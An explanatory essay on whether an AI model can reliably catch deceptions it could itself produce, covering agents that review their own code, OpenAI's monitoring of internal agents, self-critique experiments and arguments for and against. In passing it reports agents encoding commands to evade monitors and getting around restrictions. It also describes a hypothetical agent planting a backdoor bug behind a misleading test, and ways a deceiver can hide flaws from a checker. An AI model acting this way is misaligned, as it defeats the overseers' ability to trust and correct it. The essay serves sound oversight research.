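# Can an AI model reliably catch deceptions it could itself produce?

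## What it means for a model to catch its own deceptions

Large language models write text and code, and increasingly they work as *agents*, carrying out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files and sending messages. They now produce more than people can read closely, so developers use models to check the output. Very often the same model that did the work, or another copy of it, does the checking. The model or copy that produces an output is its *author*, and the one that judges it is the *checker*. This arrangement finds many errors, but researchers disagree about whether it would also catch an author that was trying to mislead.

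### Models that already check themselves

Most programmers encounter the practice in code review. A proposed change to a program, known as a pull request, traditionally needs a second programmer's approval before it joins the main code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which some 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Most respondents (82%) also said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes in. But 58% said they understand what a change is for without following every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

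In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began offering customers a team of agents that reviews every pull request. The company runs the same system on nearly all of its own pull requests, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. By October Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

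*Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the blogger paddo (2026), describes a process for reviewing code changes in which every reviewer is Claude. Claude runs the tests, and a second instance of Claude reads the change in a *fresh context*, meaning it sees the output but not the conversation that produced it. More agents hunt for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and only the findings that survive the vote reach the programmer. The results look good. Between June and September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. But paddo's logs also contain 51 changes that Claude had passed and a different model then reviewed, and in 29 of them the other model found a serious bug. That is one programmer's record, and the count doesn't show whether another pass by Claude would have found as many.

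OpenAI applies the same idea to agents' actions as well as their code. In March 2026 the company said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic with its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including its *written reasoning* (the text a model produces while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought). It found agents that encoded commands to get past monitors and agents that called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, but no real case of sabotage or scheming. Readers asked why a scheming model would report itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern, but said that several monitors, including some older models, reviewed each record. The researcher added that the misbehaviour OpenAI saw mainly came from agents being obsessed with finishing the task or appearing to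 finish it.

The system has grown since. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all internal work in which an Astra model uses tools, and that alerts humans who can stop the work. OpenAI applied a parallel system to its customers' tool-using work with Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By late October the internal system had several layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): activation probes (small classifiers that detect a property, such as lying, from a model's internal numerical states), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. In December OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still listed internal monitoring among the company's methods. A model that reads another model's record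 is now one layer of several, and most of the later layers are also models.

### A mistake and a deception

Suppose a coding agent has to make login sessions expire after 30 minutes. It stores the expiry time in milliseconds but compares it with a clock that counts in seconds. The stored number is about a thousand times too large, so the clock never reaches it and no session ever expires. The agent does not notice, and it tells the reviewer in its summary that sessions now expire after 30 minutes. This is a *mistake*, which is a false or flawed output whose author did not believe it was false.

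Now suppose another agent writes the same line on purpose, because a session that never ends gives it a way back into the system. The agent shows the reviewer the same summary and adds a test that swaps in a clock counting in milliseconds, so that the test passes. This is a *deception*, meaning output intended to make its reader believe something the author thinks is false.

A checker that is good at finding overlooked bugs may still be poor at finding planted ones. An overlooked bug falls in the checker's weak spots only by accident, while an agent planting a bug can choose a place where the checker is likely to miss it. If the checker is a copy of the author, the author can judge what the checker would notice by what it would notice itself. A 95% catch rate is an average over overlooked bugs, and a deceiver needs only one bug of the kind the checker misses. The planted bug is also disguised,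 in this case by a misleading test. Some falsehoods leave nothing in the text that would let any reader identify them. Searching for mistakes also assumes that the checker will report what it sees, which is less safe to assume of a copy that may share the author's aims.

Figures like Anthropic's, which measure the share of changes that a team undoes, are weak evidence about deception. They include only faults that somebody noticed, so they would leave out a planted bug that went undetected.

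A model's failure to catch its own mistakes also doesn't show that it would miss its own deceptions. An agent that mixed up its units when writing code may well mix them up again when checking it, because it has the same gap in its knowledge both times. But an agent that plants a bug deliberately understands the bug, and its copies have the same knowledge, so they might catch it. Much of the optimistic case rests on this argument.

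In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes mistakes, hallucinations (fluent inventions), and knowingly false statements made without intent to deceive.

They also explain why it is hard to test a checker on real deception. The two session bugs are the same line of code and differ only in the author's beliefs and aims. An opossum that plays dead fools a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model's behaviour could be either kind. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality in the model's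 summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment or just picked up a habit of harsh wording.

One way to test whether a model is deceiving or acting out of habit is to change what it has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. A dog that has learned to whine at the door so it can go and play may keep whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, which suggests habit. Testing models this way takes careful work for each case, so most experimenters instead instruct a model to deceive or put it in a story that calls for deception. They then know where the falsehood is. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceiver on request intends to deceive anyone, and they conclude that the field lacks examples that researchers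 can label with confidence. Any measured rate of catching "deceptions" therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters obtained the examples.

### Four meanings of "the same model"

Saying that a model checks itself can mean any of four arrangements. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared several of them directly in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

The checker is closest to the author when a model writes an answer and rates it in the same reply. The two then share everything, including the instructions, the reasoning so far and any plan to mislead. The model can also rate the answer in a later turn of the same conversation, where the answer appears as something it has already said. A more distant checker has the same *weights* (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds) but a fresh context, so it receives the output in a user's message, as it would anyone else's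 work. Anthropic's second instance of Claude works like this. A different model of the same family, perhaps a smaller or older one from the same developer, is more distant still. Even that model may not be an independent judge, since Khullar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour the outputs of models built like themselves.

OpenAI's monitors don't exactly fit any of the four. A separate model reads the whole record of a conversation, including the written reasoning, but treats it as evidence about another agent.

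The differences matter because the model faces a different task in each case. An agent that planted the session bug and is questioned in the same conversation may still have its plan in context. If so, it doesn't need to detect the bug, and the open question is whether it will admit planting it. A copy in a fresh context doesn't have the plan, unless the plan left traces in the code, and has to find the bug by reading. Models also tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, which Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias. Success in one case therefore doesn't guarantee success in another, and a survey answer such as "our agents review their own code" could refer to any of them.

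### What "reliably" demands

A checker's *miss rate* is the share of deceptive or wrong outputs that it passes, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest or correct outputs that it flags.

Research papers use the term "false-positive rate" in two opposite senses. In papers on answer-checking, a "positive" is an answer that the checker accepts, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker missed. In papers on monitoring, a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is an honest action that set one off. A false-positive rate of 20% is therefore dangerous in answer-checking, because the checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers, while in monitoring it means a lot of wasted work, because a fifth of honest actions set off alarms.

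Many checkers give a suspicion score, and the developer decides how high it must be to raise a flag. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare checkers without choosing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC*, the chance that a checker scores a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of code changes the models had written. The AUROC for detecting mistakes, rather than deceptions, was 0.99 when the rating came in a fresh context and 0.89 when it came in the same reply as the code.

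Because deceptions are presumably rare, even a checker with an AUROC of 0.99 can flag more honest actions than deceptive ones. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are deceptive, a checker that catches 95% of the deceptions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest actions will flag 95 deceptive actions and 999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
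| Honest actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The checker raises 1,094 flags, of which 95, fewer than one in eleven, are real deceptions. Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each takes about 182 hours, and the checker still misses five deceptions. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one honest action in a thousand. A high AUROC does not guarantee a rate that low. A checker could rank 999 honest actions as more suspicious than every one of the 100 deceptions and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

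The natural remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second checker had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first checker's, about 90 real flags and 10 false ones would remain, which a person could read in about 17 hours. The second check would also miss about five more deceptions. But copies of one model may not make independent errors. If a second copy flags the same honest actions for the same reasons, it removes few of the 999 false alarms. Adding more copies to catch the last five deceptions also helps little if they all miss the same ones. The number of missed deceptions matters more in some uses than in others. Five bad patches may do little harm if other safeguards can stop them, but a single patch that gives an agent lasting access to a company's systems could be disastrous.

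### Three positions

Three answers to the question have serious support.

- Yes: a model that knows how to build a deception has the knowledge it takes to recognise one, so a copy that reads the output can catch it.
- No: the author knows that there is a falsehood and where it lies, the checker does not, and the author can shape the output around what a copy of itself would notice.
- Yes, if the checker has the right incentive: a model can find the flaws in its own kind of work, but it does so dependably only when its training rewards it for exposing them.

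Some of the disagreement is about ability. If models are generally better at checking answers than at producing them, that favors the optimists, but how much depends on whether the advantage extends to answers built to mislead, and whether it grows or shrinks as models improve. Some of the disagreement is about willingness, meaning whether a model is lenient toward its own work, whether training can fix that, and whether it will report its own deception when asked. The rest is about access, since a checker that sees only the finished output has much less evidence than one that can also read the model's written reasoning or internal activity.

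## The case that a model can catch what it can produce

### Checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before moving to Anthropic, set out the optimists' case in several essays and talks. His argument starts from the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which Leike (2022) called "a very general property that holds across many domains" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If he is right, a checker doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks. A copy of that model should have more than enough ability, because checking is the easier task.

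Leike often uses bugs as an example. A language model that writes an entire code base may leave subtle bugs in it, and people are not very good at finding them. But if a second model points to a line and an input that makes it fail, a person can check that claim much more easily than they could have found the bug, as Leike (2023) pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

Computer science has a precise version of the principle, and a type of puzzle called 3-SAT illustrates it. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or". The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that at least one condition in every clause holds. The table shows a small puzzle with four variables, a to d, and one solver's attempts at it.

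| Clause | None true | a true | a, b true | a, b, d true | a, d true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| not a or b or d | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| not b or c or d | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| not a or not b or not d | holds | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| a or not c or not d | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

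The solver starts with every variable false, and the first clause fails. Setting a to true fixes that clause but breaks the second. Setting b to true fixes the second but breaks the third, and setting d to true breaks the fourth. The solver then has to undo an earlier choice, and setting b back to false satisfies every clause. Finding this answer took five attempts, while checking it takes one pass down the last column.

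The difference between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking one grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments, so a puzzle with 50 variables has more than a quadrillion of them. Checking one answer against 200 clauses requires looking up at most 600 values. Good solving programs avoid trying every assignment, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every puzzle.

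Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no quicker than some polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check fast. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and Leike relies on that belief, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for every 3-SAT puzzle could therefore still exist.

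Proving that an answer is wrong can be even less work than checking it in full. A critic only has to point to one failing clause, and anyone can confirm the complaint by looking up three values. Leike wants the same division of labour for AI, with a model searching and a person confirming what it finds.

Most real checking is less clear-cut than checking a 3-SAT solution, though. A 3-SAT puzzle lists every condition a correct answer must satisfy, so a dishonest solver can't hide a failing clause from someone who checks the whole list. A reviewer of real code rarely has a complete list of requirements. Leike therefore also looked for evidence outside mathematics, while conceding exceptions such as encryption and inputs designed to mislead.

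Much of that evidence comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play like the professionals, and buyers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, by his estimate, and reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

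That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 63% of the time. The committees can also agree and both be wrong, since a paper that fools one may well fool the other. The reviews are evidence that people can often recognise good work with little effort, but they are much weaker evidence about work whose author set out to fool the reviewer. Leike's example of nutritional supplements is closer to that case, because buyers can't test the pills without expensive laboratory equipment and many products don't contain what the label lists.

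### From checking work to catching a saboteur

Leike applied the argument to deception in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Suppose a model tries to plant Trojans, which are hidden instructions that do harm when the code runs. Leike said the model would presumably know they could be there "because it planted [them] itself". A copy of the model has the same knowledge. If copies generally report the problems they can detect, this copy should write a critique that exposes the Trojans.

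Researchers can measure whether copies report what they detect. They first train the model as a *discriminator*, which only has to distinguish good code from a version with a flaw in it. Then they ask the model to critique the same code. Suppose the discriminator recognises 90% of the flawed versions but the critiques mention the flaw in only 50% of them. Leike calls this difference the *discriminator-critique gap*. He told Filan that a large gap would be "very worrying", because the assistant would be leaving out problems it could detect, while a small one would be somewhat reassuring.

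This test works only if training a discriminator draws out the model's knowledge. Leike thinks it should, because the training can adjust every weight in the model and so can use anything in its internal activity. He roughly calculated that if a single artificial neuron encoded whether code was bad, the number of examples needed to identify it would be about the logarithm of the number of neurons. For a billion neurons, that is around 30 examples, since each one can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. Leike added that the real number would be larger because models don't store knowledge so tidily.

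The weaker step in the argument is from what the author knows to what its copy knows. The copy knows how to build a Trojan, which is a real advantage over a reviewer who has never heard of the technique. But in a fresh context it still has to find this particular Trojan by reading, so the argument depends on checking being easier than producing even when the author is hiding something.

Filan raised a different problem. Because people train the critic by rewarding critiques that seem good to them, the critic may learn to write convincing but empty complaints. People may then use it to train further models on the same bad standard. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and proposed testing for it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it takes to get that model past the checks.

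A year later he made what he called a "bold claim" in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). He said that if researchers solve *elicitation*, which means getting a model to use all its ability on a task, they will also have solved much of the problem of deception. One reason is that developers use models to reward other models in training and to monitor them afterwards. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, and the monitor uses its full ability, then it would catch any bad behaviour by an agent of similar size.

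He also argued that a model that uses all its abilities on its task has none left for plotting. This is less convincing because, as Leike himself recognized, a deceptive model could work honestly almost all the time and act only when a rare opportunity came up. It would still have to check on every task whether the moment had come, but checking for something like a certain date or file name might take very little effort.

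His last reason was practical. Developers who are good at elicitation can also bring out a model's ability to deceive. They can train a version of the model to lie or insert security holes, see whether their monitors catch it, and improve the monitors when they don't. This is the most useful of the three arguments because it lets developers test whether their monitors work instead of assuming that checking is easier, at least for the kinds of deception they can get a model to produce.

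### A supervisor that knows what the author knows

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls whoever judges an agent's actions the *overseer*. The overseer may not know enough to judge those actions, a problem Christiano calls *informed oversight*. If an overseer asks an AI system for an original picture, the system may copy one that the overseer has never seen. If an agent is defending a computer network, the overseer may read every log entry that the agent reads and still not understand why it blocked a particular connection.

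The natural remedy is an overseer that understands everything the agent understands. Christiano argued that someone who can work out a sophisticated decision themselves also understands why it works, and so can tell whether it works for a bad reason. He allowed for exceptions when a decision-maker finds a good action by luck, or through a very powerful search that tries a huge number of options and keeps whatever scores best. In either case the action can succeed for reasons the decision-maker doesn't know, and having the same abilities won't reveal them to the overseer.

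In the simplest form of Christiano's proposal, the overseer is part of the agent. A neural network turns its input into internal activity, and an output layer, or *head*, turns that activity into a response. The same network can have two heads. One proposes actions, and people reward it when the consequences look good. The other is the overseer, which answers questions about those actions, such as how switching on a machine will affect a room's temperature, and people reward it for accurate answers. Both heads receive the same data, including the result whenever the agent uses a calculator.

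Because the heads share one network, training can always make the supervisor report the network's beliefs about an action. Christiano expects training to settle on something else only if that scores better. The supervisor's answers should therefore be at least as accurate as the beliefs that guide the agent. The supervisor doesn't need perfect foresight and may be wrong about the temperature, as long as the agent isn't acting on better information that the supervisor doesn't report.

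But people still decide the score, with the supervisor's help. If they can't tell an accurate answer from a persuasive one, the training may favour the persuasive one, which is a version of Filan's worry. Christiano has said that his research focuses on cases where the supervisor's answers fail to use something the agent implicitly understands.

Critics object that an agent might learn to plan years ahead while its supervisor can only judge plans for the next day. Christiano replies by asking how the agent acquired the new skill. If it reasons from known facts or learns from experiments in the world, the supervisor can reason from the same facts and learn from the same experiments. It is fair to require anyone who predicts that the agent will surpass its supervisor to name a way of improving that helps with making plans but not with judging them, and this requirement is the strongest part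 of his case.

The two-headed design assumes much more access than most self-checking provides. The supervising head can draw on the internal activity that produced the action, so it could at least in principle find the reasons for that action. With the agent that made login sessions last forever by comparing milliseconds with seconds, a supervising head could use any internal activity that represented the fact that sessions would never end. A copy that reviews the code in a fresh context gets only the code and the agent's misleading summary, and has to work out the rest.

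Christiano saw two main ways for this kind of training to fail. People's evaluations might not be good enough, or the model might behave well in training only so that it could pursue its own aims later. He offered AI supervisors as an answer only to the first. In the second case, the model's supervising head might share its aims, and knowledge alone wouldn't make that head report the deception.

### One model that answers and criticises

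Saunders, Yeh, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early and influential test of the optimistic case in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write short summaries that answered a question about a passage, and also to criticise such summaries. In one example, the passage was about a king who turned out to be a character in the video game *Minecraft*. The model's summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game.

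The same model learned both tasks by imitating examples from people. It learned three others the same way: judging whether a summary had any flaw, judging whether a critique was helpful, and rewriting a summary in response to a critique. The researchers trained it on all the tasks together so that the critic and the author would have the same abilities. They expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the author "knew" about. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a model can criticise its own kind of work, though the summaries were written to be good, not to deceive.

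The main experiment tested whether the critiques helped people find faults in summaries. Paid workers listed as many faults in a summary as they could, half of the time alone and half of the time with up to eight critiques from the model. They found about 50% more faults with the critiques. When the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, workers found at least one fault in 54% of the summaries without help and in 78% with it. Many of the extra faults were minor, but the number of serious ones rose as well.

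People who see a model's critiques might report more flaws only because they accept bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues also tested summaries with planted flaws. They asked workers to write summaries that were clearly wrong but whose flaws would take a reader a long time to find. Each writer recorded the flaw and later checked whether other workers had found it. Workers with the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when workers had help and 73% when they didn't, which suggests that the model wasn't just persuading people to accept bad critiques.

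This is good evidence that a model's critiques can help people see through a deliberately misleading text. It is weaker evidence that the model can catch deceptions reliably, since people with its help still missed 55% of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy for people to check.

More importantly for self-checking, people wrote the misleading summaries, so the model wasn't catching its own deception. A person planting a flaw chooses something that other people are likely to overlook, and a model may notice it easily because its weaknesses are different. It would not have that advantage over a copy of itself. People may not even be very good at hiding flaws from each other. When an audience member asked Leike about the planted flaws in this experiment, he acknowledged that some might not be hard to find.

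Leike's talk described the method in general terms and credited it to William Saunders. Researchers take a real answer, add a flaw to it, show a checker either the original or the altered version, and see whether the checker finds the flaw they added. They don't need to know whether the original was perfect, only that the altered version is worse. An audience member pointed out that a checker might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that avoiding such clues could be difficult. A checker that relied on them would do better in the test than against a flaw that was in the answer from the start.

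Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better summaries, which left less to criticise. People found no fault in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. The remaining faults were also harder for a model to criticise well. Even so, larger models produced helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs, so the models' skill at criticising grew faster than the difficulty of the task.

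This is perhaps the paper's most encouraging result for optimists. If it had gone the other way, each new model would have been worse at checking itself than the last. But Saunders and colleagues had "no strong reason to believe" that the pattern was a fundamental trend, and the results on artificial tasks such as addition were less clear. Their training data also contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, though they thought this made little difference. The faults were mistakes rather than deceptions, and the models had learned only from human examples. The researchers did not know whether the trend would hold if they trained both the author and the critic with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

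The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. The benefit depended on generating several critiques and picking the one the model rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best one worked about as well, so critiques had no clear advantage for fixing mistakes. Unlike a new summary, though, a critique shows a person what was wrong with the old one.

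### Flaws that the model detected but did not state

A critic can fail to notice a flaw, or notice it but not describe it. To separate these failures, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, which they call generation, discrimination and critique (G, D and C).

Suppose a model writes two summaries of a news story, and one leaves out that the main witness later withdrew her statement. G is the average quality of a single summary, with no checking. To measure D, researchers have the model score how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and they keep the one it rates less likely to be flawed. To measure C, they have the model write a critique of each summary, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and they keep the summary with the less serious criticism. The model can do well on D with only a vague sense that something is missing, but to do well on C it has to say that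 the witness withdrew her statement or make another criticism a person would accept.

The researchers then compared the chosen summary with a single one from the same model. A perfect judge of two summaries would score 75%. Half of the time, the single summary is already the better of the two, which counts as a tie and earns half a point. The rest of the time, the judge's choice wins and earns a full point. A judge that chooses at random would score 50%.

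The differences between the three scores are the paper's *generator-discriminator-critique gaps*. If D is higher than G, the model can identify its own poor answers. If C is higher than G, its critiques can help a person choose better answers. If D is higher than C, the model can detect flaws it does not explain.

D and C were both higher than G on nearly every task that the models could do at all, so a model's judgments of its own work contained real information, as the optimists would predict. (Later studies have measured this advantage on much newer models.) But in summarisation D was also higher than C, and the difference stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

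Among the artificial tasks, C was higher than D on addition and reading-comprehension questions but lower on 3-SAT, even though a critique there only requires naming one failing clause.

Two features of the method make the size of the gap uncertain. People judged each critique before it counted towards C, so a model could make a doubtful complaint and let the person decide whether it was right. This raises C and makes the gap look smaller. D may also partly measure something other than knowledge of flaws. The researchers noted that a model might recognise a certain worker's writing style and guess that this worker's summaries tend to be poor. It would then give the right verdict without having any flaw to report, and the gap would look larger than it should.

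In an appendix, the researchers returned to the misleading summaries, this time without human evaluators. They gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead, and measured how well it could pick out the honest one. The model's yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary was flawed worked better than its critiques, but gave no explanation that a person could check. Generating more critiques and using the one the model rated most helpful narrowed the difference but seemed unlikely to close it.

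Critiques could still be useful where people's labels are wrong. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. A model trained on people's labels of safe and unsafe code wouldn't learn to flag the hole, because the labels would be wrong. A critic might find it by looking for problems that people could verify once they were pointed out. OpenAI took this idea further by training critics specifically to find bugs.

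In his 2022 essay, Leike was more optimistic about the gap than Saunders and colleagues. He called it "surprisingly small" and said that his team had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, even in coding tasks they had built for the purpose. He still worried that the gap didn't shrink as models grew. The models that Saunders and colleagues tested had learned to criticise by imitating people who were trying to find flaws, so they had no obvious reason to withhold any. The gap therefore shows how much a critic may leave out even when it is cooperating.

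## The case that it cannot: the deceiver knows something the checker does not

The models that wrote summaries in OpenAI's experiments weren't trying to fool their critic. Pessimists think checking looks easier than producing mainly because people have compared the two on tasks where nobody was trying to make checking hard.

### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to using P and NP to argue that checking work is generally easier than producing it. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so in his view the theory supports a much less impressive claim, that checking is easier than producing for problems that are easy to check. This leaves open how many of the tasks people want to give to AI are easy to check.

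His counterexample concerns programs that *halt*, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts. Even very short programs can be hard to judge. For example, a few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop on finding some. That program never halts, but knowing this requires Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

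The proof that no perfect halting checker can exist goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If one existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes any program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the prediction is "halts", the contrary program loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker can't be perfect.

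This trick works because the programmer can run the checker inside the program. A model whose checker is a copy of itself can do something loosely similar by revising code until the code no longer looks suspicious to it. But the model can't predict its copy exactly, and the copy may notice something the model missed.

### One program at a time

Defenders of Leike's principle answer that a reviewer has to judge only one program at a time, not every possible program, and can send it back if it isn't clear that it halts. An honest author can easily write a program that clearly halts. Turing's proof rules out only a single method that works on all programs. Wentworth's example would matter in practice only if some particular programs were easier to write than to check, and the proof doesn't identify any.

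A copy can also check an answer by redoing the task. If a user asks for the total of 500 invoices, the checker can add them up itself and compare, so checking never has to take much more work than producing the answer did. Redoing the task is less useful when there are many good answers, since two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, and it fails when the author also set the problem.

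The defenders are right that the halting problem doesn't make checking hopeless, since a reviewer can safely reject any output it is unsure about. This works less well against a deceptive author, because the reviewer can be confident and wrong. The agent that deliberately broke the login sessions submitted simple-looking code and a test that passed, so the reviewer had no reason to reject it.

Defenders add that Leike's point about bugs, which are easier to confirm than to find, also applies to deliberate tricks. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. One defender who looked at some results judged that a layperson could recognise the attack soon after someone pointed it out. This is encouraging for a person with a good AI critic. But when a model checks itself, the copy is the critic, and it has to find the trick before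 anyone can confirm it. It has to spread its effort over the whole program to find one flaw that the author could put all its effort into hiding.

The two sides also disagree about what it means that there are no known examples of flaws people can't recognise even after an explanation. Pessimists say people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. Defenders reply that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred, and see how common each kind is. With software, they can also settle an argument about a flaw by carrying out the attack. The defenders have the stronger argument because they propose something researchers can measure, although a measurement made with known tricks could still miss unknown ones.

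The difficulty of checking also depends on how much the checker has to catch. Reviewing a scientific paper takes far less work than writing one, partly because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If missing an error were severely punished, hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers, and the same penalty for making one would deter nearly everyone from writing them. For a lot of delegated work, a fair chance of catching a cheat is good enough, but not where a single undetected cheat would be disastrous.

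### What the author has and its copy lacks

A copy in a fresh context has the author's skills and general knowledge, but it lacks whatever the author found out or decided during the work. A deceptive author can make that difference very large.

The deceiver chooses where to put the fault, so only the checker has to search for it. Suppose a deceiver writes a payroll program that pays everyone correctly except the employee with one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so a checker that tests a million of them at random has a 1% chance of hitting the right one. A checker that reads the code might spot the exception, so the deceiver also has to disguise it. But the deceiver can look through many possible exceptions and pick the one that is easiest to disguise.

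The deceiver also has the easier task. It starts with the hidden fact and builds the output around it, while the checker has to work backwards from the output. Some calculations, like mixing paint, are easy to do and hard to reverse.

Finally, the author controls what the checker sees. It can hand over the code and withhold the failed tests, the discarded drafts and the reason for an odd choice. A copy in a fresh context has no other way to get this information, unlike the supervisor in Christiano's two-headed design.

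### Two secret primes

A small arithmetic example combines these advantages. Suppose the author secretly picks two prime numbers, 53 and 61, publishes their product, 3,233, and falsely states that the smaller prime ends in 7. A quick look at the last digits does not expose the lie, because a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 also ends in 3. (Had the author said "ends in 8", the checker could have rejected it at once, since 3,233 is odd.) But the checker can catch the deception with very little work by dividing 3,233 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, because the sixteenth prime it tries, 53, divides exactly.

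Now suppose the primes have 309 digits each. The author can still find them easily, because about one in 355 odd numbers of that size is prime and computers can test for primes quickly. Multiplying the two by the school method takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a tiny fraction of a second. If the checker tried dividing the 617-digit product by one prime after another, it could need more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but no published method can factor a number of this kind in practice on an ordinary computer. No one knows how to learn the last digit of the smaller prime without finding the prime itself, either. A copy that has only the product and the statement can therefore do no better than guess, which means an AUROC of 0.5.

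The checker is a copy of the author, equally able, and could have set the same puzzle just as quickly. The asymmetry between finding and checking that Leike relies on now works against the checker, because the author started with the solution and the checker has to find it. Making both models better at mathematics doesn't help the checker unless they learn to factor large numbers, and the author can respond to modest progress by choosing longer primes.

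The author has to choose the primes unpredictably. If it made up two numbers itself, a copy of it might make up the same two. If it uses a computer's random-number generator instead, the primes won't be in any copy's weights, even though a copy can multiply primes and build a Trojan just as the author can.

The example of the prime's last digit refutes the general claim that a model can catch *any* deception it can produce. But a false statement about that digit would harm hardly anyone, and the example leaves open how many of the deceptions people care about depend on a secret of this kind.

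### Whether factoring is still hard

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI made some progress on it in 2026. Much of the interest in factoring comes from RSA, a widely used encryption system whose keys are based on it. An RSA user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review.

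In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) described this as the second record in 16 days but still considered RSA-2048 out of reach for ordinary computers. Claude helped coordinate a lot of computing capacity but did not discover a new algorithm. RSA-2048 uses 617-digit numbers, like the one in the example. By the standard formula for the general number field sieve, long the best public method, factoring one of those takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

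Two months later, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

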